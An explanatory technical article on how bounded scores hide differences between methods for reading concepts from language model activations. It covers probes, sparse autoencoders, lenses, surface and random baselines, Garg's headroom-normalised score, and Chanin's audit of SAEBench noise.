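# Floor and ceiling effects in comparisons of methods for reading concepts from language models

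## What readout methods do, and how a bounded score hides their differences

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, and uses them to compute the next word. A readout method is any procedure for identifying which concept those activations carry, for example that a text is about basketball or that a statement is false. Researchers compare readout methods by scoring them on shared tasks. Every method scores near the top on a very easy task (a ceiling effect) and near the bottom on a very hard one (a floor effect), so in both cases the scores give little evidence about which method is better.

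If two methods each reach an accuracy of 0.99 on a task with two possible answers, they may be equally good, or one may be much better and the task too easy to show the difference. To tell which, we need to know something about what the methods do and how a score behaves near its limits.

### The methods and their scores

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, asking, for example, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the model on each prompt and kept the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Among other classifiers, they fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates into a probability of "yes". Accuracy is the share of items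 that the probe answers correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, because it does not depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". For a numerical target, such as a city's latitude, the probe is a regression and the usual score is R-squared, the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for.

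A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first rewrites the activation as a longer list of features. In the basic form described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), an encoder maps the activation x to features h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training uses no concept labels. It minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises a poor rebuild and the second pushes most features to zero. To read out a concept, the researcher picks the k features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples and trains a probe only on those. Karvonen and colleagues used k of 1, 2 and 5 and scored by accuracy, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used 16 and 128 and scored by AUROC. The same dataset is a much harder test at k = 1, because a single feature has to match the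 concept almost exactly, while 128 features can each cover part of it.

A lens needs no labelled examples. It takes the activation at one layer and position and scores every token in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the intermediate activation, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, fitted to match the model's final next-word prediction. The Jacobian lens uses a map computed from the average effect of an activation on the model's present and later output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares all three on prompts with a known intermediate concept. For example, a model asked for the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake has to identify Tchaikovsky first.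 The score is pass@k, the share of these intermediate concepts that appear among the lens's top k tokens at any layer.

Steering writes a concept into a model. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, divide it into a concept operator, often a vector representing the concept, and a steering function that uses the operator to change the model's activations or weights. The early methods in their survey took the difference in activations between inputs that show the concept and inputs that show its opposite, and added that vector to the activations on new inputs. Another language model often grades the resulting text, rating on a short scale how strongly it expresses the concept. When the correct answer is known, it is enough to count how often the model gives it. For example, *Verbalizable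 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports how often swapping one intermediate concept for another changed the model's top answer to the one the swap implied.

### Three bounds on a score

Scores can pile up at either end of a scale because the scale cuts them off or because it compresses them. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes the first case, in which a person whose true score lies above the scale's maximum is recorded at the maximum, so the data don't show how far above it the score was. A judge's ratings of steered text from 0 to 2 are cut off in this way, and so are pass@10 scores, which give a lens the same credit for ranking the concept first as for ranking it tenth.

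Under a squeeze, each further improvement still raises the score, but by less. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) formalize this in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*. If you map a score between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale, add a fixed amount there and map the result back, the change in the score goes to zero as the score approaches 1. A larger test set can reveal a difference that a squeeze has made small, but adding more items of the same kind doesn't help once every item sits at a cut-off.

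The word "ceiling" can refer to two different numbers. The end of the scale belongs to the metric, and for accuracy it is 1. The best score the data allow belongs to the task and is often lower. If 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test set are wrong at random, a perfect method scores 0.95 against them. (Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem when they studied label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels and left the test labels alone.)

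Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed such a limit exactly for small models that pool the results of simulated studies and have to infer how much the studies truly differ. For one target quantity, the best attainable R-squared was 0.82 before a shift in the data and 0.47 after it. The score of a probe on the largest model fell from 0.64 to 0.40 over the same shift. Because 0.40 is close to the new limit, the fall does not by itself show that the model lost information. Garg measures headroom as the gap between what simple inputs already predict and this limit.

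Chance level is the score of a method that has no information about the concept. It is rarely the lowest score on the scale, and it varies by metric.

| Score | End of the scale | Score without information |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | The share of the most common answer; 0.5 with two balanced classes |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5, whatever the class balance |
| R-squared | 1 | 0, from predicting the average every time; worse predictions go below 0 |
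| pass@k | 1 | Close to 0 for small k, since k words are a tiny part of the vocabulary |
| Judge rating | The top grade | The rating that unsteered text receives |

Accuracy and AUROC, the first two rows, can differ sharply. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both the training and test data. At either end of that range, a rule that gives every item the more common answer has an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy of 0.95, so the floor for accuracy is 0.95.

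### A worked example

Suppose a method's accuracy on a task is σ(s − d), where s is the method's strength, d is the task's difficulty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose also that method A's strength exceeds method B's by 1, and that only the task changes.

| B's strength minus difficulty | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of A | Visible gap |
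|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easy task) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 0 (middling task) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| −5 (very hard task) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |

The logistic function has slope p(1 − p) at accuracy p, so a small advantage δ in strength raises accuracy by about p(1 − p)δ. That is a quarter of δ at p = 0.5 and about a hundredth of δ at p = 0.99. Someone who saw only the accuracies might conclude that A helps on tasks with middling accuracy and hardly at all on others, although its advantage in strength is the same on every task by construction.

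Guessing scores above zero on most classification tasks. If a guess is right with probability c, the curve becomes c + (1 − c)σ(s − d). It now rises from c to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so every gap is multiplied by 1 − c. For a balanced yes-or-no task, c = 0.5, which halves the three gaps to 0.6, 11.6 and 0.6 points.

This second curve can produce the tie at 0.99. If B is at 3.5 and A is at 4.5, their accuracies are 0.9853 and 0.9945, which both round to 0.99, yet B makes about 2.7 times as many mistakes. If the difficulty rises by 3.5, the methods score 0.75 and 0.87. Whether the difference could be detected at the original difficulty depends on the number of test items. On 100 items, the minimum in the collection of Kantamneni and colleagues, the expected difference is about one mistake.

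The example assumes a logistic curve and a constant advantage for one method, and either assumption may fail in real data. The logistic function is one of many S-shaped curves. Šimkovic and Träuble found in simulations that converting scores to an unbounded scale before analysis worked best overall, but that the benefit depended on matching the conversion to the kind of ceiling or floor in the data. The advantage may also vary, with one method winning on easy tasks and losing on hard ones. Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that fits S-shaped curves to actual answers, offers ways to check these assumptions.

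### Where the terms come from

The terms "floor effect" and "ceiling effect" come from psychological and health measurement, where the scores belong to people filling in tests and questionnaires. In 1995 McHorney and Tarlov, in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, examined five health surveys and defined floor and ceiling effects as the percentages of a sample with the worst and the best possible score. A survey met their standard if 1% to 15% of respondents were at an extreme, and failed if more than 15% were. In community studies of one survey, the Nottingham Health Profile, between 48% and 78% of respondents had the best possible score, depending on the scale. McHorney and Tarlov were not surprised, because the surveys tended to treat health as the absence of limitations. The 15% rule is still used, for example in *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values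 for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures in Japan. The rule is a convention about the share of respondents, and it does not carry over directly to a comparison of four probes, where a single probe at the top already makes 25%. It is easier to apply to graded outputs, by counting how many steered texts received the top rating.

### Two opposite errors

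One error is to call methods equal when the task is saturated, meaning that all of them score at or near its ceiling. This oversight is common in the older field too. Wang and Li cite a review in which over 57% of the articles using t-tests, which compare two averages, treated scores affected by a ceiling or floor as true scores.

Researchers can also use a ceiling to excuse a null result. In 2008 the psychologist Schnall reported that people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication with the same materials found no difference, and Schnall objected that too many participants in both groups had given the maximum rating. In one of the reanalyses that Šimkovic and Träuble recount, a critic simulated data with a similar ceiling and found that the replication would still have had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect. Scores near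 the maximum are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a study missed a real difference.

Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised that SAE probes showed no advantage over ordinary probes with plentiful, balanced data, and they moved to settings where SAE features seemed more likely to help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made the classes imbalanced, corrupted the training labels and altered the test text. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these settings. An overly easy task is therefore a poor explanation for the first result, although an average over 113 datasets could still hide an advantage on the few that were neither too easy nor too hard to show it.

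The opposite error is to call a concept absent when the task is too hard for the method. On the association and poetry prompts, two of the six sets in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts. A researcher with only that lens might have concluded that the model did not represent them, but the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both recovered more from the same prompts. The paper attributes the tuned lens's result to the text that followed the position where the lenses were applied, which was a period in one set and a line break in the other. A lens fitted to predict the next token reveals little about the intermediate concepts at such a position. If all three lenses had scored near zero, a researcher could not have told from these prompts which lens was better or whether the model represented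 the concepts.

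## Finding a task's real floor and ceiling

A task's real floor is how well the concept can be predicted without anything the model has learned, and its real ceiling is how well it can be predicted from everything in the input. These limits are rarely 0.5 and 1, because a probe can beat chance by picking up the wording of a text, and it can fall short of a perfect score when some labels are wrong or the input doesn't determine the answer. A researcher can measure both limits before scoring any method.

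### Chance and surface baselines

Researchers have computed nearly every kind of baseline for the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves without ever showing it the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

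In their data, a probe that always answers "empty" is right 52.95% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) guessed the most likely colour of each square at each point in the game and got 61.8%. Garg built three sets of features, each containing the one before. The move number and the square's position gave an accuracy of 62%, close to Nanda and colleagues' result. Adding details of the last few moves raised it to 66%, and adding whether anyone had played on the square, who, and how long ago raised it to 80%.

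That last set describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A constant guess scores 0.46 on Garg's sample of positions, so a probe with an accuracy of 0.75 is far above chance, but that accuracy is not evidence that the activations reflect the flips.

All three are surface baselines. For text, the usual features are n-grams, which are runs of a few consecutive letters or words. For tagging individual words, a common baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. Garg fitted the text baselines on the same training examples as the published probes and on the exact strings the model received. He tried linear and nonlinear predictors, chose the best on validation data and scored it once on the test set. A carelessly fitted baseline makes the floor too low, which exaggerates the advantage of every probe above it.

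### Untrained models and random labels

A surface baseline covers only the shortcuts that the researcher thought of. A probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model covers others, because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained recurrent networks on part-of-speech tagging and on a finer grammatical task with 1,327 tags. With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging and 8 points behind on the finer task. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained network and below the most-frequent-tag baseline.

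Zhang and Bowman suspected that a large training set let the probes memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, and the classifiers did better with hidden states from the untrained network than with those from any trained one. The amount of labelled data therefore helps to set the floor. If trained and untrained models score almost the same, cutting the probe's training set is an easy way to check whether memorisation was hiding a difference.

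The random-model baseline also depends on how well the probe is trained. Li and colleagues found that linear probes misclassified 26.7% to 28.9% of squares in a random Othello-GPT and 20.4% to 23.1% in the trained one, a modest gain. Nonlinear probes had an error of 1.7% at the best layer of the trained model and about 26% in the random one. Nanda and colleagues reported that linear probes on a random model were only 34% to 37% accurate, about half the accuracy Li and colleagues had found and worse than always answering "empty". A trained probe should at least learn to give that constant answer, so a baseline that scores lower is a sign of a poor fit and should not be used as a floor.

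Random labels test the probe rather than the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help on this control task, so a probe can only learn it by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

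Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are nearly equal on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have reached much of its score by memorising. Selectivity also separated representations with similar accuracies. A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, had an accuracy of 97.2% and a selectivity of 26.0, compared with 96.6% and 31.4 on the second layer and 96.3% and 20.6 on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the model has computed from context.

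A probe can score higher on a control task than on the real task, so the control score is not a floor. On the task of identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on, one of Hewitt and Liang's probes scored 92.3% with the real labels and 93.0% with random ones. A control task also has a ceiling, because no probe can memorise the label of a word that is missing from its training data. That ceiling is the share of test words that occur in the training data, plus the share that don't but are guessed correctly.

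*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a more basic objection, that the control task doesn't resemble language. The task requires "love" to be either a noun or a verb, never both, and its best solver is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control gave a misleading result. A probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the control's assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels.

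Control labels are more informative when researchers design them to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers studied had a higher AUROC than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone could not account for their scores.

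### The best attainable score

The quality of the labels and the information in the input determine the ceiling. Suppose each yes-or-no test label is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else. A probe whose true accuracy is a then scores ε + (1 − 2ε)a. At the 5% error rate of the earlier example, this lowers the maximum score to 95% and shrinks every gap between two probes by a tenth. Two annotators who each err at this rate agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which is 90.5% here, so their rate of agreement gives an estimate of ε. The estimate is too low if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

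Neuroscientists have long used a similar limit, the "noise ceiling". Garg describes it as the part of a neural response that repeats across identical trials, which no model can exceed. The targets in his four real genetic datasets were themselves estimates, so Garg randomly split the cells in each dataset, computed the target from one half, and gave the other half to the model and the baselines. If both halves had shared the same cells, the predictor used for the ceiling could have recomputed the target, including its noise.

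Even perfect labels may be impossible to predict from the input. Activations are a function of the input, so they can't contain more information about the target than the input does. If researchers simulated the data, they can compute the best possible score exactly. With real data, they usually estimate it by training a strong predictor on the full input, but the estimate tends to be too low. This method fails for many questions about language models. For example, no one can learn where a city is from its name and a few thousand other names, so a model that gets it right is using knowledge from its own training.

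### Headroom and the normalised score

Garg turns the two limits into a scale. His framework comes from a single-author preprint, so the results below depend on one researcher's code and choice of features. It starts from a target T (the quantity to read out), the full input I, and restricted information O, which is the part of the input that should not count as evidence of the computation in question. For a numerical target the definitions are:

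- floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)
- ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)
- headroom = ceiling − floor
- U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

E[Var(T | O)] is the average squared error that remains when the best possible predictor uses only O, so the floor is the highest R-squared attainable from O alone. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of R-squared. U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers, so it is 0 at the floor, 1 at the ceiling, and negative when the probe scores below the floor.

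Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose the task is to tell whether a reviewer liked a film. If the word "great" appears in every favourable review and no others, counting words is enough to solve the task, so the floor rises to the ceiling. Using reviews without such an obvious cue would lower the floor again. The ceiling can also fall to the floor, for example if every review is cut to its first three words and the text no longer shows whether the reviewer liked the film. In that case the task needs longer excerpts.

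Garg states this for a target that depends on O and a hidden variable Z, where the rest of the input, X, gives evidence about Z. He proves two upper bounds on the headroom. The first is E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T), where L(O) is the fastest rate at which the target can change with Z. It goes to zero when the target stops depending on Z. The second is M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)), where M is the most that Z can change the target and MI is the information that X carries about Z beyond O. It goes to zero when X adds no such information.

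Garg's main test of U is the simulation described earlier, in which small transformers pool the results of 32 studies at a time. The model receives each study's reported effect and sampling variance σᵢ², and has to estimate the true average effect across the studies. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that the model doesn't receive. A good estimate gives study i the weight 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The probe's target is log S₁, where S₁ is the sum of these weights. The sampling variances are the restricted information O, and the reported effects are the evidence about τ².

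Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise made up 71% of a study's total variance, up from a typical 31%. The floors and ceilings in the table are exact.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe on the largest model | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. Headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling fell, so the score dropped mainly because the reported effects contained less information about τ². The small rise in U is not evidence of improvement, since U varied by 0.06 to 0.08 across five training runs.

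U measures what a probe can extract from the activations, but the model may use that information poorly, so U can stay stable even if the model's predictions get worse after the shift. Before the shift, the largest model's prediction error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ². Afterwards, it was about twice the ideal estimator's error. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because the ideal estimator has information that the model lacks.

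### Four published claims against their floors

Garg applied the same calculation to four well-known claims about what language models represent. The scores in the table are R-squared for places and accuracy for the rest, all with a ceiling of 1. Where two values appear, the first is for a smaller model and the second is for a larger one.

| Target | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
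| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

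Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that the coordinates of a named place can be read from the activations of Llama-2. Garg's floor uses only the spelling of the name. Spelling accounts for a large part of the score worldwide, but the probes recover most of what remains. In New York City, where names often contain a borough or a street number, the larger model's score lies within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's lies below it. These scores therefore can't show whether the models have a map of the city or the probes are only picking up clues in the names. The same study also probed for dates, and the smaller model scored 0.79 for both historical figures and works of entertainment. The floor was 0.60 for historical figures and 0.16 for works of entertainment, so the same raw score gives a U of 0.46 for the figures and 0.75 for the works.

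Nanda and colleagues relabelled each Othello disc as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, which raised the accuracy of their linear probes from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The difference is larger when measured against the floor, which is a description of the board that ignores flips. The probe for black and white scores below this floor, while the probe for mine and theirs recovers nearly all of the effect of the flips.

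The negative value is partly due to how Garg trained his probes. He used about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies, and he says this makes his probe scores lower bounds. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues had an accuracy of 79.6%, which would put U near 0. Their best nonlinear probe, at 98.3%, would have a U of about 0.9. Garg's nonlinear probe scored 0.89 and had a U of 0.45. These figures are rough because the test positions differed. They don't change the verdict on the linear probe, but they suggest that 0.45 greatly understates U for a nonlinear probe.

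**Truth.** Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, the wording of a statement predicts its truth at close to chance. The exceptions are two sets of number comparisons, where wording alone sets a floor of 0.97 and 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on the same set can improve on it by at most 0.03 and 0.01. The evidence for their claim is much stronger when the probe is tested on a different kind of statement from the one it was trained on, which also makes the task harder. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, a classifier that uses only wording scores at chance, while the published probes reach 0.97.

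Garg doesn't compute U for two other transfers. A wording baseline trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the clues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. That gives a floor of 0.00, which isn't a sensible zero point for a scale on a balanced yes-or-no task.

**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A baseline using n-grams of the conversation reaches 0.92 to 0.98, and each probe's accuracy falls within this floor's 95% interval. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with given attributes, so the text contained clues to those attributes by design. When Garg trained the baseline on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell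 to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that some of the clues were habits of the model that wrote the conversations. Garg notes that these results don't show that the chat model lacks a representation of its user.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can undervalue a representation that lacks the information the baseline uses. Suppose that 10% of words have an ambiguous part of speech, that word identity gives the right tag for 95% of all words, and that a representation encodes only the tags of the ambiguous words. A probe on that representation tags the ambiguous 10% correctly. If it also guesses correctly on 30% of the other words, its accuracy is 37%, which is 58 points below the baseline, even though the representation encodes the correct tags for the words the baseline gets wrong.

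Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together. The gain is the second score minus the first, which is 5 points in the example. With simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and its second layer had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent gap between the layers came from word-identity information that the second layer had lost.

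The method gives a floor but no ceiling. When Garg applied it to the simulated studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 under the shift, but the headroom, estimated with linear predictors, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 both times, so the smaller gain does not show that the representation had become worse. On Othello the two approaches agree. Activations add nothing to disc placement when the labels are black and white (a gain of −0.001), but they add 18 points when the labels are mine and theirs.

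Conditional probing is the safer way to compare methods when one of them might drop surface information, as a sparse autoencoder with few active features could. With ideal predictors, U can understate but not overstate what a representation adds beyond O.

### How far to trust the normalised score

U depends heavily on which simple inputs the researcher allows. With Garg's three sets of Othello features, the U of the same linear probe is 0.33, 0.24 and −0.30. Each value is the correct answer to a different question, and only the last question is about flips. U also depends on the type of predictor. Garg got his best floor from boosted decision trees, and when he used linear predictors for both the floor and the probe, −0.30 became −0.07. He recommends choosing the allowed inputs before looking at any probe score, and reporting several nested baselines when no single one is obviously right.

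The floor used for text can differ from the formal floor, which is the best prediction that anyone could make from O. The n-grams of a short name nearly determine the name, so in principle they carry almost the same information as the input, and the formal headroom would be close to zero. Garg acknowledges this and treats the floor in these cases as what a predictor can learn from O with the probe's own training data. This baseline is reasonable, but it depends on the size of the training set and the strength of the predictor.

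The ceiling is uncertain in a similar way. A ceiling of 1 is exact for Othello, where the moves determine the board, but it may be too high for other tasks, which would lower a positive U. If the best attainable R-squared for places worldwide were 0.95, the smaller model's U would rise from 0.70 to about 0.79. A floor that is too low raises U instead, so Garg treats these values as approximate. Even in the simulation, where the exact ceiling is known, U depends on which ceiling is used. On the original data, U was 0.78 with the exact ceiling, which gives the share of everything the input reveals. It was 0.95 with a ceiling estimated using linear predictors, which gives the share of what a linear predictor could get from a set of hand-built features.

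Small headroom makes all of these problems worse. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, accuracies of 0.96 and 0.97 become U values of 0.2 and 0.4, so one method appears twice as good as the other. On 1,000 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.006, which becomes about 0.12 on the U scale, not counting variation between training runs. Lowering the floor to 0.94 would change the U values to 0.33 and 0.50, while lowering the ceiling to 0.98 instead would change them to 0.33 and 0.67. Garg's results for user attributes have this problem, with headroom between 0.02 and 0.08, so for them he relies on the raw scores and the floor's confidence interval.

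U can't change the order of methods on a single task, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another. It scales the differences and the noise equally, so it doesn't make tied methods easier to distinguish. It is more useful for choosing which tasks to include in a comparison and for comparing results across tasks. The few tasks with the least headroom can dominate an average of U over many tasks, so it makes sense to set a minimum headroom in advance and report raw scores for any task below it.

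## Telling a saturated task from a real tie

Two methods can score alike because they are equally good, because the task is saturated, or because the test is too small or noisy to show a difference. To tell which, a researcher needs to know whether methods of different quality get different scores on the task, and how much one method's score varies when the test is repeated.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured both for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He audited six of the tests in SAEBench, the benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues, using real SAEs and synthetic ones whose quality he could compute.

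### Scores against known quality

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model's activations, so Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, each a random direction. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees and the other 5,504 stand alone. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and a parent can have at most one active child. To produce an activation, the synthetic model picks a set of active features, gives each a random strength and adds up their directions.

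Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so it could represent at most a quarter of the true ones, and Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent. To measure an SAE's quality, he paired each of its feature directions with a different true direction and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The SAEs' scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

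He then tested the SAEs by sparse probing, in which a probe uses only the k most relevant SAE features to predict whether a given true feature is active. At k = 16, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE. SAEs of very different quality would have looked tied on these scores alone.

The tie broke when Chanin also had the probe detect harder targets, which were combinations of two or three features, such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both active". All the target features are among the 4,096 that the SAEs should have learned. The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and true quality, which is 1 if both put the SAEs in the same order.

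| Target | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Combinations rank the SAEs much better than single features do at k = 16, but worse at k = 1. A likely reason is that combinations have a low ceiling at k = 1. Suppose the probe has to detect whether either of two equally rare features is active, on a test set with as many positives as negatives. A perfect SAE has a separate feature for each, but at k = 1 the probe can use only one of them. It finds about half of the positives and rejects nearly all of the negatives, for an accuracy of about 75%. Any SAE that represents one of the two features well reaches the same score. At k = 16 the probe can use both, so its accuracy depends on how well the SAE represents each.

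Difficulty therefore depends on the probe's budget and the target's complexity together. It makes sense to score every method at several budgets, on simple and complex targets, and see where the scores differ before declaring a tie.

The result at k = 16 is better supported than the reversal at k = 1. With 35 SAEs, the gap of 0.38 at k = 16 is nearly three times its approximate standard error, while the gap of 0.22 at k = 1 is less than one and a half times its standard error. Combinations do better at both budgets on Chanin's second measure of quality, which is whether SAE features are active on the right inputs (0.47 against 0.31 at k = 1, and 0.51 against −0.22 at k = 16).

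The saturation depends on the synthetic model. Chanin repeated the single-feature test at k = 16 on three variants with five SAEs each, and the correlations were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.00. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the audit and the synthetic generator have the same first author.

### How much a score moves by itself

Chanin measured the noise in each test by running it five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93s to be significantly different at the 5% level. The 2.78 is the t value for a standard deviation estimated from five runs, and the √2 accounts for the noise in both scores.

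Karvonen and colleagues designed two of the tests to check whether a small group of SAE features isolates a concept. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researcher trains a probe for a profession on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. The researcher then zeroes the N SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher trains one probe per class and zeroes the N features that matter most to one of them. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'.

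| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
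| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP has a floor effect at small N. At N = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the mean score is 0.025. The standard deviation is 0.010, the same as at N = 500, but it is 39% of the mean score instead of 3%. By the formula above, the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, so an SAE that scores 0.025 can't be reliably distinguished from one that scores zero or one that scores 0.06.

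*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEBench single-feature probing accuracy of 0.787 for an SAE trained on 25 million tokens and 0.805 for one trained on 500 million. The difference of 0.018 is about half the threshold from Chanin's runs for the five-dataset version. His threshold comes from a different SAE, though, and he found that the noise can vary about twofold between SAEs.

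Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. The formula gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin's own figures of 1.6s and 1.0s are lower than his formula implies.)

Rerunning a test on one SAE doesn't capture the noise from training. To include it, Chanin trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, each with three random seeds. He divided each metric's variance into parts due to the variant, the training seed and when in training he took the score. In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one run in a thousand.

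Only 7 of 34 metrics passed that mark. Four of them measure how the SAE rebuilds activations rather than how it represents concepts. The other three are probing on 113 datasets at k = 1 and at k = 5, and a test of whether editing SAE features can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For probing on five datasets at k = 1, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%, and each of the three seeds produced a different winner. This disagreement is weak evidence by itself, since picking randomly among four variants would give three different winners 38% of the time.

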